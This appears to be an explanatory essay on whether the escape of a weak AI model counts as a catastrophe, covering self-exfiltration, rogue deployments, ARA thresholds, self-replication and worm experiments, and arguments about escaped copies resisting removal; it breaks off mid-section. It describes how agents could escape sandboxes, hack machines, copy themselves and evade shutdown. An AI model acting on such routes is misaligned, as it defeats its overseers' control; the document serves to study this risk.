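# Should an escape by a weak AI model count as a catastrophe?

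## What it means to call an escape a catastrophe

An AI system escapes when it runs or acts outside the limits its developer or operator set, without their permission. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI write threat models, which describe step by step how a harm could happen. Some of these end at the escape, on the view that the catastrophe has already happened once an AI system is running outside human authority, even if it has not damaged anything. Others continue until people have been harmed or power has changed hands.

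The difference between an escape and a catastrophe may not matter much for a very capable system, because its escape would probably lead to something worse. It matters a good deal for a weak model, meaning one that could not cause large-scale harm even if it ran freely. Such a model can still escape, and whether its escape belongs in the same category as a war or a pandemic depends partly on the kind of escape and partly on what people intend to do once they call it a catastrophe.

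### Models, weights, scaffolds and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Some developers let anybody download their models' weights, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such models "open-weight".

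A model on its own only produces outputs. Developers add a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and the ability to act over many steps. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which can create files, use websites or hand tasks to other agents with little or no human oversight.

These pieces usually sit on different machines. *but have the weights left the server*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes the likely arrangement at a large AI company. An inference server runs the model, a scaffold server keeps track of what the agent is doing, and an execution server runs the code the agent writes. Outsiders inferred much of this, though one participant notes that OpenAI's documentation for its o1 model describes a similar design. If this description is right, an agent can break out of the machine where its code runs and still have no access to its weights.

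### Four events that people call an escape

People use "escape" for at least four different events. Only some of them amount to unsanctioned persistent operation, meaning that the system keeps running and nobody with authority over it has agreed to this or can easily stop it.

The mildest kind of escape is acting outside a test environment. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach. An agent might leave it by, for example, getting onto the open internet from a machine that was meant to be offline. The agent is then acting outside the sandbox, but its weights have not moved, and everything stops when the operator ends the run. This is not persistent operation, although the agent can do damage before the run ends, and operators do not always notice quickly.

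An agent might also start unauthorised copies of a model inside the developer's own data centre. The independent evaluation group METR, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes two forms this could take inside a company: a complete new instance with its own chips, or a program with privileged access to a model the company is already running. Whether such a deployment counts as persistent depends on how long it stays hidden, since the developer owns the machines and can switch them off. Anthropic sets the threshold at a few days and classifies anything shorter separately. METR similarly distinguishes starting a rogue deployment from making it robust, and concluded that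 agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 could plausibly have started small ones but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures.

Self-exfiltration is a model copying its own weights to computers its developer does not control. The copy may last indefinitely, but it does nothing until someone or something runs it, so self-exfiltration is not yet persistent operation. It is still a risk even if the model fails to operate on the outside server, because, as Anthropic points out, criminals might find the weights easier to steal from there.

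The remaining event is persistent operation in the full sense, in which the copied model keeps itself running on outside computers. It has a scaffold, and it pays for or steals computing power. Anthropic treats copying and continued operation as a single pathway to harm but judges the two steps separately. In its judgment, getting the weights out undetected would take considerable planning and knowledge of the company's systems, and keeping a self-sufficient operation going undetected would require sustained effort at tasks near or beyond the limits of Claude Mythos Preview.

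Some cases fall between these. A participant in *but have the weights left the server* observes that the scaffold could leave while the weights stay behind. From an outside machine, it could keep calling the model on the developer's own servers, using stolen credentials or, once the model is on public sale, stolen money. This would persist until the credentials or money ran out. Proof that the weights never moved is therefore reassuring but not conclusive.

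### Where a threat model stops

The endpoint of a threat model is the outcome at which the harm counts as having occurred. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper about detecting loss of control from publicly available information, sets an endpoint that escape alone would not reach. In its main scenario, an agent escapes from its developer and then accumulates computing power, money, labour or infrastructure in ways that lead to significant harm.

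Anthropic sets its endpoint earlier, at a rise in the risk of later harm. It prioritizes cases where the rise would be very large, such as an increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe. The increase is relative, so a rise from 2% to 3% would be enough.

There are practical reasons to count the escape itself as the catastrophe, rather than the harm that might follow. A developer's monitoring and access controls work on its own machines, so it loses most of its means of intervening once a system is running elsewhere. There are also too many routes from escape to disaster for anyone to trace them all. Finally, evaluators can test in a sealed network whether a model can copy itself, but they cannot stage a takeover.

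Let *p* be the probability that a model escapes, and *q* the probability that an escape leads to disaster. The probability of disaster by this route is *p* × *q*, but a threat model that ends at the escape leaves out *q*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1 in 100. If *q* is 1 in 2, the probability of disaster is 1 in 200, and the probability of escape is a fair approximation of it. If *q* is 1 in 100,000, as it might be for a weak model, the probability of disaster is 1 in 10 million, and treating escapes as disasters would overstate the risk by a factor of 100,000.

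In *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, Buck Shlegeris, who works on keeping untrusted AI systems under control, distinguishes two kinds of catastrophe. A terminal catastrophe is the end state that people wanted to avoid. An instrumental catastrophe is an event that takes the situation out of their control, so that the terminal catastrophe is now likely and much harder to prevent. Shlegeris sometimes uses "catastrophe" for an AI getting out of its data centre. In this post, however, an escape alone does not qualify, because Shlegeris reserves the word for unacceptable end results, such as an AI amassing power, launching nuclear weapons or starting a war.

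Shlegeris writes about models powerful enough to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe if nobody took any safety measures. The escape of a weaker model may not even be an instrumental catastrophe. The model might be very hard to get back, but if it cannot bring about the terminal outcome, its escape has not made that outcome likely.

Definitions of "loss of control" have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Taken literally, this definition doesn't require harm, so a harmless program on enough scattered machines would meet it. They clearly mean something more serious, because they add that a system would need advanced capabilities to reach that point, including the ability to evade oversight and block countermeasures. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss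 of Control Incident Management*, adopts their definition, arguing that it narrows the field to catastrophic and existential risks, but concedes in a footnote that scenarios in which nobody can regain control will not always lead to catastrophe.

### Three rules

There are three main candidates for a rule about when an escape counts as catastrophic:

- Every-escape rule: any unsanctioned persistent operation counts as catastrophic, whatever the model can do.
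- Capability rule: unsanctioned persistent operation counts as catastrophic only if the model is above a stated level of capability.
- Damage rule: the grade of an escape depends on the harm it does and how long that harm lasts, and it is catastrophic only at the top of the scale.

Both the every-escape rule and the capability rule can count an escape as a catastrophe before it does any damage. Both also require persistence, so an agent that left its sandbox for only an afternoon would not trigger either rule, though it could trigger the damage rule if it did enough damage in that time. The capability rule also has to specify a level of capability. One common candidate is autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), a model's ability to earn resources, make working copies of itself and cope with obstacles without human help.

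A scale already exists for the damage rule. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, sorts cases by severity and persistence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises severity as how many people a case affects and how much, and persistence as how hard its consequences are to interrupt. A case low on both is a "deviation", one with high severity but low persistence is "bounded loss of control", and one high on both is "strict loss of control".

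Persistence here describes the consequences, not the program. A program can run for years without consequences that anyone would want to interrupt. The three degrees also have no name for consequences with low severity and high persistence, such as a nuisance that nobody can get rid of. Many escapes by weak models would probably be of this kind.

### What the label is for

In practice, "count as catastrophic" can mean at least four things, and a rule that works well for one purpose may work badly for another.

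Calling an escape a catastrophe can mean that a safety argument must show it will not happen. Developers and regulators sometimes rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. If an escape counts as a catastrophe by itself, the developer of every model has to show that the model will not escape, however little it could do afterwards. That takes effort away from securing more dangerous systems. But a developer who does not count escapes as catastrophes has to show that the model is weak, which may be harder than securing it.

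The label can also be used to trigger reporting. Missing a report is far worse than filing an unnecessary one, because a missing report may hide a fault that a more capable model will exploit later, while an unnecessary one takes up some staff time. A broad rule therefore makes sense for this purpose, even if not every reported event was a disaster.

Counting a harmless program's escape as a catastrophe would be dangerous in itself if it led a government to take emergency measures against the program. Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of measures for an AI that is deliberately undermining human control. The lowest consists of monitoring more closely, isolating particular systems and using other AI systems against it. The middle class includes shutting down networks and denying the AI computing infrastructure, and the highest extends to shutting down power supplies and production. Gruetzemacher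 expects any incident in the upper two classes to do extreme harm to society, partly through the response itself, since a loss of power could affect life-support equipment. Gruetzemacher therefore defines loss of control narrowly and matches the classes of measures to the severity of the incident.

Finally, the label can stand for a score in a risk estimate. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, so an analyst can give an escape a low severity score without deciding whether it counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic does roughly this, in words instead of numbers. It lists the limited stakes of self-exfiltration as a "moderate mitigating factor" because, even if Claude got its weights out and kept an operation going, its potential to cause major or irreversible harm this way appeared low compared with most of the other pathways. It adds that the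 reduction in risk from catching Claude in the attempt arguably outweighs the damage from a successful escape. This argument is consistent with a modest severity score but would be odd if Anthropic considered the escape a catastrophe.

### A forgotten model on a rented server

Suppose a student downloads a small open-weight model, rents a server and writes a scaffold that collects headlines every hour and posts a summary on a web page. The student's bank card expires, the account lapses and the login stops working. Because of a billing fault, the hosting company never switches the machine off, and the student forgets about it.

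The model has not tried to do anything, but the definition of escape does not require it to. It is still running after its operator's permission expired. It is less clear that nobody can readily stop it, because a technician who knew about it could do so in seconds. Suppose, then, that the company has been through two mergers and has no record of which machine the model is running on.

This escape is a catastrophe under the every-escape rule, but not under the capability rule at any threshold anyone is likely to propose. It gets the lowest grade under the damage rule because, until the hardware fails, it only wastes some electricity and runs up an unpaid bill. It also adds almost nothing to what was possible before, because anyone can download the same weights and run them on purpose.

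The every-escape rule works worst in this case as a condition on safety arguments. A developer who publishes weights cannot promise that no user will ever forget a server, so the rule would forbid the release of any open-weight model, however small. It would also be absurd as a trigger for emergency measures, since cutting off the data centre would hurt every other customer. It looks much better as a trigger for reporting, because a short report might lead the company to find the billing fault and perhaps other forgotten machines, one of which could be running something worse. The event would add almost nothing to a risk estimate, and no one would need to decide whether to call it a catastrophe.

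The other two rules can lead to different results when one detail of the case changes. If the student had been running a highly capable model on the same hourly chore, the escape would be a catastrophe under the capability rule but would still get the lowest grade under the damage rule. If instead the small model's scaffold had gone wrong and filled a hospital's booking system with false appointments, the damage grade would be higher, but the escape would still not be a catastrophe under the capability rule. If the harm became very large, that would be evidence that the model had not been weak after all, and whoever set the capability threshold would have to change it after the event.

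## What makes an escaped model weak

The student's news summariser is weak by any standard, because it can only collect headlines on its forgotten server. Most models are harder to judge, because people often argue about weakness using evidence of something other than harm, such as whether the model escaped or copied itself.

### Four separate abilities

Several abilities lie between an escape and a disaster, and a model can have some of them without the others:

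- Getting out: escaping in the first place.
- Staying running: paying for or stealing computing power, repairing faults and avoiding shutdown.
- Growing in number: adding working copies faster than people or accidents remove them.
- Causing large-scale harm: doing serious damage to many people, for example through cyberattacks or help with weapons.

Escaping is the poorest guide to a model's other abilities, because it depends so much on the security around the model. A mediocre agent can leave a badly configured sandbox, and an open-weight model needs no skill to be outside its developer's control. Self-copying is also a narrow skill, which ordinary computer viruses have had for decades without being able to do much else. A model that could give expert help with a biological weapon might still be unable to keep a server running for a week.

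Evaluators now tend to measure these abilities separately. *Signals in the Noise* describes SOCK, a 2025 benchmark with separate sets of levels for replication and persistence. The tests in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) include a self-replication score based on steps such as finding the agent's own files and copying them to another machine. Separate tests cover the ability to write working cyberattacks and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. A model could score well on replication and badly on all the other tests.

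The same distinction appears in work on policy. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, with separate entries for the release of autonomous models and the release of catastrophically dangerous ones. Barnett considers both almost impossible to reverse. The "catastrophically dangerous" category includes models that someone could modify to cause direct harm or that could substantially help to build a harmful successor. A model that is harmless as it stands could therefore fall into this category, though it is disputed whether escaped models would develop in this way.

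### The ARA threshold

Staying running has the most developed definition of the four. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) broke autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) down into making money, turning money into computing power, installing the model and its scaffold on new machines, and noticing when a strategy has failed and trying another. They left out the ability to escape because they wanted a threshold that would help to bound the risk even if somebody leaked or stole the model's weights.

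Hjalmar Wijk, one of the group, drafted a more concrete threshold the same year, as a tentative, unofficial proposal. The hypothetical system starts out free in an unmonitored data centre, with a machine for running code, internet access, a copy of its own weights and scaffold, and a modest amount of money. To reach the threshold it must, without human help, earn more than it spends, buy computing power with the proceeds and install copies of itself that have roughly the resources it began with. It must also have a plausible chance of surviving attempts to shut it down, either because it is hard to detect or because it can get computing power in several ways.

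Nobody can test all of this in a laboratory, so Wijk made four simplifying assumptions:

- The system only has to go from one copy to a few. The tester assumes that it could go on to make many.
- It only has to be plausibly resilient. The tester does not have to show that it would survive a real effort to shut it down.
- It only has to cope with changes about as large as the world might see in a year, such as a website closing or a few banks tightening their checks.
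- Where a realistic test would be unsafe or impractical, the tester gives the system favourable conditions.

All four make the threshold easier to reach. Wijk calls them conservative because a tester who uses them is more likely to overestimate a model than to miss a dangerous one.

Even this version is expensive to test and involves many judgment calls, so Wijk also sketched some shorter tasks. Almost any system capable of ARA could do the "necessary" ones, such as opening an email account and a cloud account, installing a small language model on a rented server, or fixing a minor bug in its web browser. A model that fails them is very likely below the threshold, but one that passes them all may be below it too, because the tasks do not require it to earn money or adapt to serious obstacles.

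The "borderline" tasks are harder. They include completing a website contract worth about $2,000 and retraining a language model to handle longer texts. A system capable of ARA might fail some of these tasks and find other ways to get what it needs. Wijk suggested that a developer could limit the risk by making sure no agent built on its models could complete more than some fraction, such as half, of tasks at about this level.

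A system can meet the threshold without hurting anyone. An agent that built websites for satisfied customers, spent the profits on servers and could keep a few copies of itself running would qualify, provided it was hard enough to find. The threshold also excludes some dangerous systems, such as a model that could design a dangerous pathogen but couldn't reliably keep up its server payments. Kinniment and colleagues worried that ARA makes it much harder to put an upper limit on harm. Once a system can multiply outside human control, anyone assessing it has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over several years, including fairly crude crimes such as blackmail on a huge scale. This is a good reason to be wary of systems above the threshold, but it doesn't show that all of them could cause large-scale harm, or that all systems below it are safe.

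### What the replication experiments measured

In the first ARA evaluation, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks chosen to be easier than ARA. The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 attempts, all on four simple tasks such as finding a password on a computer or looking up a figure on Wikipedia. They often made sensible plans but then got stuck in loops, invented results or misread error messages. One was supposed to make its scaffold restart after any crash, but issued a command that would have killed the scaffold if it had been running on that machine. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA, but that the tests could not rule out ARA for the next generation.

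A year later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested two freely available models in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They told each model to make a running copy of itself on the same device. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 5 of 10. The labels 72B and 70B give the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights.

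In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) then gave 32 models ten trials each and required them to set up the copy in a separate computing environment. Eleven models succeeded at least once, with a highest success rate of 70%. The smallest of the eleven had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. Models with greater general ability tended to succeed more often, and none with an average score below 39 on LiveBench, a public benchmark, succeeded.

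Critics objected that these tests supplied the hard parts. In the 2025 version, the researchers gave the agent the login details it needed to obtain a second environment, which came with a suitable processor. The folder it had to copy already contained scripts for starting the model. The agent still had to work out the procedure, and the researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list. But it did not have to find a machine, pay for one or hide, and a trial counted as a success once the copy was running and answered a greeting. The experiments are good evidence that fairly small models can copy themselves when they have access to a suitable environment. They are very weak evidence about whether the copies could keep running, and they did not test for large-scale harm.

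The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures a wider range of skills. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 groups of tasks, which cover obtaining weights, money and computing power, replicating onto new machines, and keeping access to them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on 11 of these groups. By the summer of 2025, two models were above 60%. The strongest models did best at getting money and computing power and struggled with replicating and keeping access. AISI judged at the time that these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the whole sequence without anyone noticing.

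RepliBench tests the component tasks of replication separately, so a failure is more informative than a success. UK AISI explains that a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but one that can might still fail to put them together. A model with a 60% chance at each of four stages, and only one attempt at each, would get through all four about 13% of the time.

The Fudan researchers had given their agents access to the machine they were copying themselves onto. In May 2026, the research group Palisade Research published a test without that help. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told agents to break into another machine and set up a working model there. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Anthropic's Claude models have no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.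 These are the results, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task:

| Model | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 of 36 (100%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 37 (100%) | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 of 36 (97%) | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30 of 47 (64%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9 of 25 (36%) | 0 of 25 (0%) |
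| Qwen3.6-35B | 25 of 31 (81%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 (58%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Breaking in and setting up a copy are different skills. Claude Opus 4 took control of the target every time but almost never left a working copy, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, usually left one. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4 over seven months. Larger models don't always do better, since the smallest Qwen model beat one more than four times its size.

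The copies could also make copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B went from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the opening instruction. But when the researchers tested Qwen3.5-122B one step at a time, it succeeded only 19% of the time on the first machine, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At those rates, the chance of three successes in a row is about one in a thousand, although a real agent could keep retrying.

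The targets in this experiment were easy. Each had one simple flaw, no defences and the large processors that the model needed, and the instructions named the machine to attack. Air and colleagues think that finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and suitably equipped is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of research on models released up to mid-2025, rated the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it covered had conflicting results. The 2026 results would strengthen the case that models can replicate, at least against easy targets. They do not resolve the review's other concern, that no study it examined reliably showed how models behave in the real world. Responsible researchers may never be able to run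 a study that shows this for the most dangerous abilities.

### From one copy to many

A population of copies also loses members when money runs out, stolen credentials expire or somebody switches off a machine. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) describe this in *Ecology of AI Agents* with an equation adapted from population biology. They count only active copies that can help add others, so weights stored on a server do not count.

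Let *s* be the probability that one agent's attempt to add more agents succeeds, *k* the average number that a success adds, and *m* the fraction of agents lost in the time an attempt takes. A population of *N* agents then gains *k* × *s* × *N* agents on average and loses *m* × *N*. *N* appears on both sides, so it cancels out, and the population grows only if

*s* > *m* / *k*

Suppose that a success adds two agents on average and that a tenth of the population disappears in each interval. The threshold for growth is then a 5% success rate. At 4% the population will shrink, however large it is at the start, and at 6% it will grow exponentially.

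Collaboration changes this, because a group may succeed where any one of its members would fail. Suppose half the agents disappear in each interval and a joint success adds one new agent for every existing one, so the threshold for growth is 50%. A lone agent succeeds only 10% of the time, but each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by a tenth of its current value. A group of 32 would succeed about 47% of the time and shrink, while a group of 64 would succeed about 52% of the time and grow.

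A model that could not spread from a single escaped copy might therefore spread from a hundred. Crawley and Tanaka conclude that tests on small groups cannot show that larger ones are safe. Large groups are already in ordinary use. They note that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem. However, their theory is deliberately simple, and they do not offer it as a precise forecast. They assume that usable machines never run short and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. If either assumption is wrong, the growth could slow or stop.

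### Weak compared with what?

The loss rate in this equation depends largely on the defenders. If companies detect intruders faster and cancel stolen credentials sooner, the threshold rises, and a model that could have spread no longer can. A model that is weak against a well-run bank may be strong against a neglected office network. Many defenders are currently slow. In Air and colleagues' experiments, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a 2024 report that put the median time for a company to detect an intrusion at 10 days, which is long enough for an agent that fails most of the time to retry many times.

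An escaped model's weakness also depends on the models that other people are lawfully using. Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws, so if an escaped model is well behind the best ones, the flaws it could most easily exploit may already be fixed. People also gain less from misusing an escaped model if they can download an equally good one. UK AISI cites estimates that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. With a gap of that size, the escape of a leading closed model would give criminals an advantage for less than a year.

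Better defences reduce the harm that a model can do, while the availability of similar models reduces only the harm that its escape adds. If those similar models could all cause a disaster, the escaped one could too, so it would be wrong to call it weak just because many others like it are available.

Both comparisons change with time. An escaped model's weights stay the same unless someone retrains them, while defences often improve, so a model that was dangerous when it escaped may be weak a few years later. A model can also become more dangerous after it escapes, because people find better ways to use old models. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised average success on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40% over a basic one. Kinniment and colleagues similarly warned that their tests measured four particular agents and did not set an upper limit on what someone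 else might build from the same models. Anyone who calls a model weak should therefore say when they tested it, with what scaffold and against what defences.

### A poor reasoner with one dangerous skill

The definition of a weak model is hardest to apply to one that does badly on general tests but is very good at one dangerous thing. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this. The researchers built a computer worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another, and ran it on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor. Models of this size tend to retry failed attacks, lose track of which machine they are connected to and write code with syntax errors. The researchers compensated with an elaborate scaffold that gave the model the technical information it needed at each stage.

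The worm ran 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. On average it took control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20, or about 62% of the network. Individual attempts to take control succeeded 44% of the time, but when one copy failed, others tried again. Three of the machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. The worm gained full control of these in 41 of 67 attempts by using published information about the flaws, so its skill was not limited to what the model had learned in training.

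The test conditions helped the worm a great deal. Every machine had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit, and none had antivirus software or intrusion detection. The researchers had also written tools that automated much of the process of installing a new copy. In the main runs, the worm used a shared pool of processors, so it did not have to set up the model on the machines it captured. That step succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts when the researchers tested it separately.

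This model is weak at general reasoning, but the definition is about harm, and worms have caused enormous harm without any reasoning. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage later the same year. Both used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. So a low score on general tests doesn't prove that a model is weak if it can spread through real networks. Guan and colleagues haven't shown that their model can do this, because real networks have defences and many machines without an obvious flaw. Still, it would be rash to call the model weak until someone shows that it can't.

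Suppose, finally, that a model cannot manage a server and its one dangerous skill is expert knowledge of pathogens. If it escaped and nobody found it, it would do nothing until the account lapsed. If the words "ran freely" in the definition of a weak model cover only what a model does by itself, this one is weak. But a criminal who found the copy could ask it for help, and the developer could not block the request. Kinniment and colleagues designed the ARA threshold with leaked and stolen weights in mind, and the same concern applies here. It seems better to also count what people could do with a model. By that standard this one is not weak, even though it might fail every task on Wijk's lists.

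## Whether a weak escaped model can become dangerous later

A test of a model's abilities describes the model on the day of the test. An escaped system might have years in which to multiply and improve, and some researchers think that even one that was harmless at first could become dangerous in that time. If so, there is a case for treating a weak model's escape as a catastrophe, because people would already have lost their best chance of preventing the later harm. The argument has four premises:

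1. Nobody can completely remove an escaped system.
2. The system can grow in number.
3. It can improve, either by retraining itself or by switching to a stronger model.
4. Attempts to remove it leave behind the copies that are hardest to remove, so the population becomes more resistant to shutdown.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, then at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, put forward a version of this argument in 2024 and started a long online exchange. Segerie called ARA with full adaptation, including the ability to hide and resist shutdown, a point of no return, and gave a 60% probability that it would lead to a gradual loss of control. Segerie expected early versions to be "very dumb" and thought people might be able to stop them if they became too disruptive, but found the next generation terrifying. On this view, a weak model's escape matters only if the early versions can lead to the later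 ones.

### Removing every copy

Segerie argued that by the time an agent capable of ARA had escaped, its weights would already be on file-sharing networks, where nobody could delete them. Restarting every machine at the large cloud companies would not be enough, because the agent could spread again from a single surviving copy. People could download the model and relaunch it, or it could lie dormant on home computers.

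A model's weights are small enough to hide. Barnett notes that those of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and that no one has solved the problem of verifying that every copy has been deleted. Barnett also cites a report from the research organisation RAND on extreme measures against a dangerous escaped AI, such as shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics. No government would consider these measures for a weak model, and even they might fail, since some data centres have shielding.

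Hjalmar Wijk, who had drafted the ARA threshold, defended the narrower claim that roughly human-level rogue AIs might be hard to shut down entirely, even if the world made a concerted effort. Such AIs could recruit people to buy processors in shops, order more through fake start-ups, and place the machines with hosting firms that ask few questions. They could also work in dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security. Wijk pointed out that insurgent groups and hacker networks have been very difficult to eliminate, even with great effort.

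Wijk did not claim that these AIs could take over or do significant damage, or that they would ever hold even 5% of the world's AI processors. Wijk also did not defend the idea that "somewhat dumb" agents could cause a massive disaster by replicating. The operation Wijk described does not require superhuman ability, but much of it is challenging, and a model that cannot carry it out will be much easier to remove.

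Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who disagreed with Segerie on most points, thought that growth would make escaped AIs easier to catch. A group of them that spent millions of dollars on computing would in effect be a large criminal organisation, which the authorities have many ways to detect. But somebody has to be looking, and another participant put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at only about 60%, partly because the public might not object to AIs that behaved like small, law-abiding companies. A weak model is especially likely to benefit from this lack of concern.

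So it is very plausible that nobody could delete every copy of an escaped model's weights. But weights on a disk do nothing, and the argument depends on a population of running copies that can sustain itself, which takes money or a steady supply of stolen machines.

### A growth calculation

According to Segerie, the economics depend on whether an AI can keep earning as much as a graphics processor costs, say $1 an hour. An AI that earns more can pay for copies of itself, and their number will grow exponentially for a while, though Segerie expected the growth to level off.

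Some illustrative figures show how this works. Suppose that each copy earns $1.20 an hour and costs $1.00 an hour to run, and that starting a new copy costs $50. Each copy then saves $0.20 an hour, or $4.80 a day, and can pay for another in a little over ten days. In a large population, the number of copies grows by 4.80 / 50, or 9.6%, a day. Defenders also remove some fraction of the copies each day, so

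daily growth = 24 × (hourly earnings − hourly running cost) / start-up cost − fraction removed

This is what happens to a population of 100 copies:

| Removed each day | Net change each day | Copies after 30 days | Copies after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +9.6% | 1,564 | about 383,000 |
| 5% | +4.6% | 385 | 5,726 |
| 12% | −2.4% | 48 | 11 |

With 5% removal, the population doubles about every 15 days. With 12%, it halves about every four weeks and will probably die out.

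Small changes can reverse either result. If each copy earned slightly more than $1.25 an hour, the population would grow despite 12% removal. If earnings fell to $1.10, it would shrink even with 5% removal. An escape that is fading away could therefore start to spread after a minor improvement in the model, and slightly better policing could make a spreading one fade away.

The calculated growth cannot last long. With 5% removal, 100 copies would become more than a billion within a year, but well before then they would run short of paid work and drive up the price of processors. No one knows the real values, either. A system that steals its computing power, like the worm that Guan and colleagues built, has no running costs, but it loses a machine whenever an owner notices the infection and removes it. The student's news summariser neither earns money nor steals computing power, so it remains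 a single copy.

### Catching up with the laboratories

A larger population of weak models might do more harm than a small one, but the argument becomes much stronger if the models also improve. Ngo mainly objected that they would fall behind. Escaped AIs would be "operating at the fringes of human society", constantly fighting off attempts to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to keep up with the leading laboratories while using far less computing power. Ngo found it much more worrying that people would meanwhile be deliberately giving sensitive work, including the development of better AI, to millions of other AIs that might have harmful goals of their own.

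Hardware requirements support Ngo's objection. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, while running it takes only a few. Escaped copies scattered over small machines could therefore keep running but would struggle to train a better model from scratch.

The barrier gets lower over time because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An escaped group with a thousandth of the computing power needed to train some dangerous model today could train an equivalent model in a little over six years at the slowest rate, or in less than two at the fastest, if it learned the new methods. By then, defenders would have much better models too. Ngo's objection is therefore strong if danger depends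 on being ahead of everyone else, but weaker for abilities that would be dangerous at any time, such as designing a pathogen.

Segerie replied that escaped AIs would not need to match the laboratories' pace if AI development were paused. Ngo thought that a world able to pause AI development could also easily throttle escaped AIs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that this reduced the risk but did not think it eliminated the risk. Escaped AIs might not need human employees, who make ordinary AI projects easier to track. Greenblatt guessed that having quite powerful AIs at large might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work, so that a 50% chance of success, for example, would fall to 40%.

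This is a substantial harm, and the escaped AIs could cause it without attacking anyone. However, Greenblatt was writing about powerful AIs. A weak one would hardly affect a slowdown unless it had already improved a lot.

An escaped model may be able to rely on improvements that other people make. Segerie expected most of the progress to come from the open-source community, which finds ways to shrink models and run them across several machines, and which has strong economic reasons to build better agents. This seems the most likely way for a weak model to become dangerous after escaping. But people could apply the same improvements to copies that never escaped, so the escape itself would add little to the danger.

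Modest improvements could still matter if they affected how a group grows. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 agents succeeds in adding to its number 10% of the time, but it would need to succeed 20% of the time to grow. Larger groups succeed slightly more often, and a group would need more than about 463 agents to grow. If a better model raised the 16 agents' success rate to 15%, the same formula would put this threshold at about 90 agents. These figures come from a simple theory, and Crawley and Tanaka do not know whether any current group of agents is near such a threshold.

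### Agents that spread as text

Switching to a stronger model is much easier than training one, especially for an agent that has no weights of its own. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, describes how such agents might spread, focusing on OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. An OpenClaw agent uses a model that an AI company hosts on its servers and charges for. A few text files hold each agent's personality, instructions and memory, which make it distinct. These files total about 50 kilobytes, less than a millionth of the size of a large model's weights.

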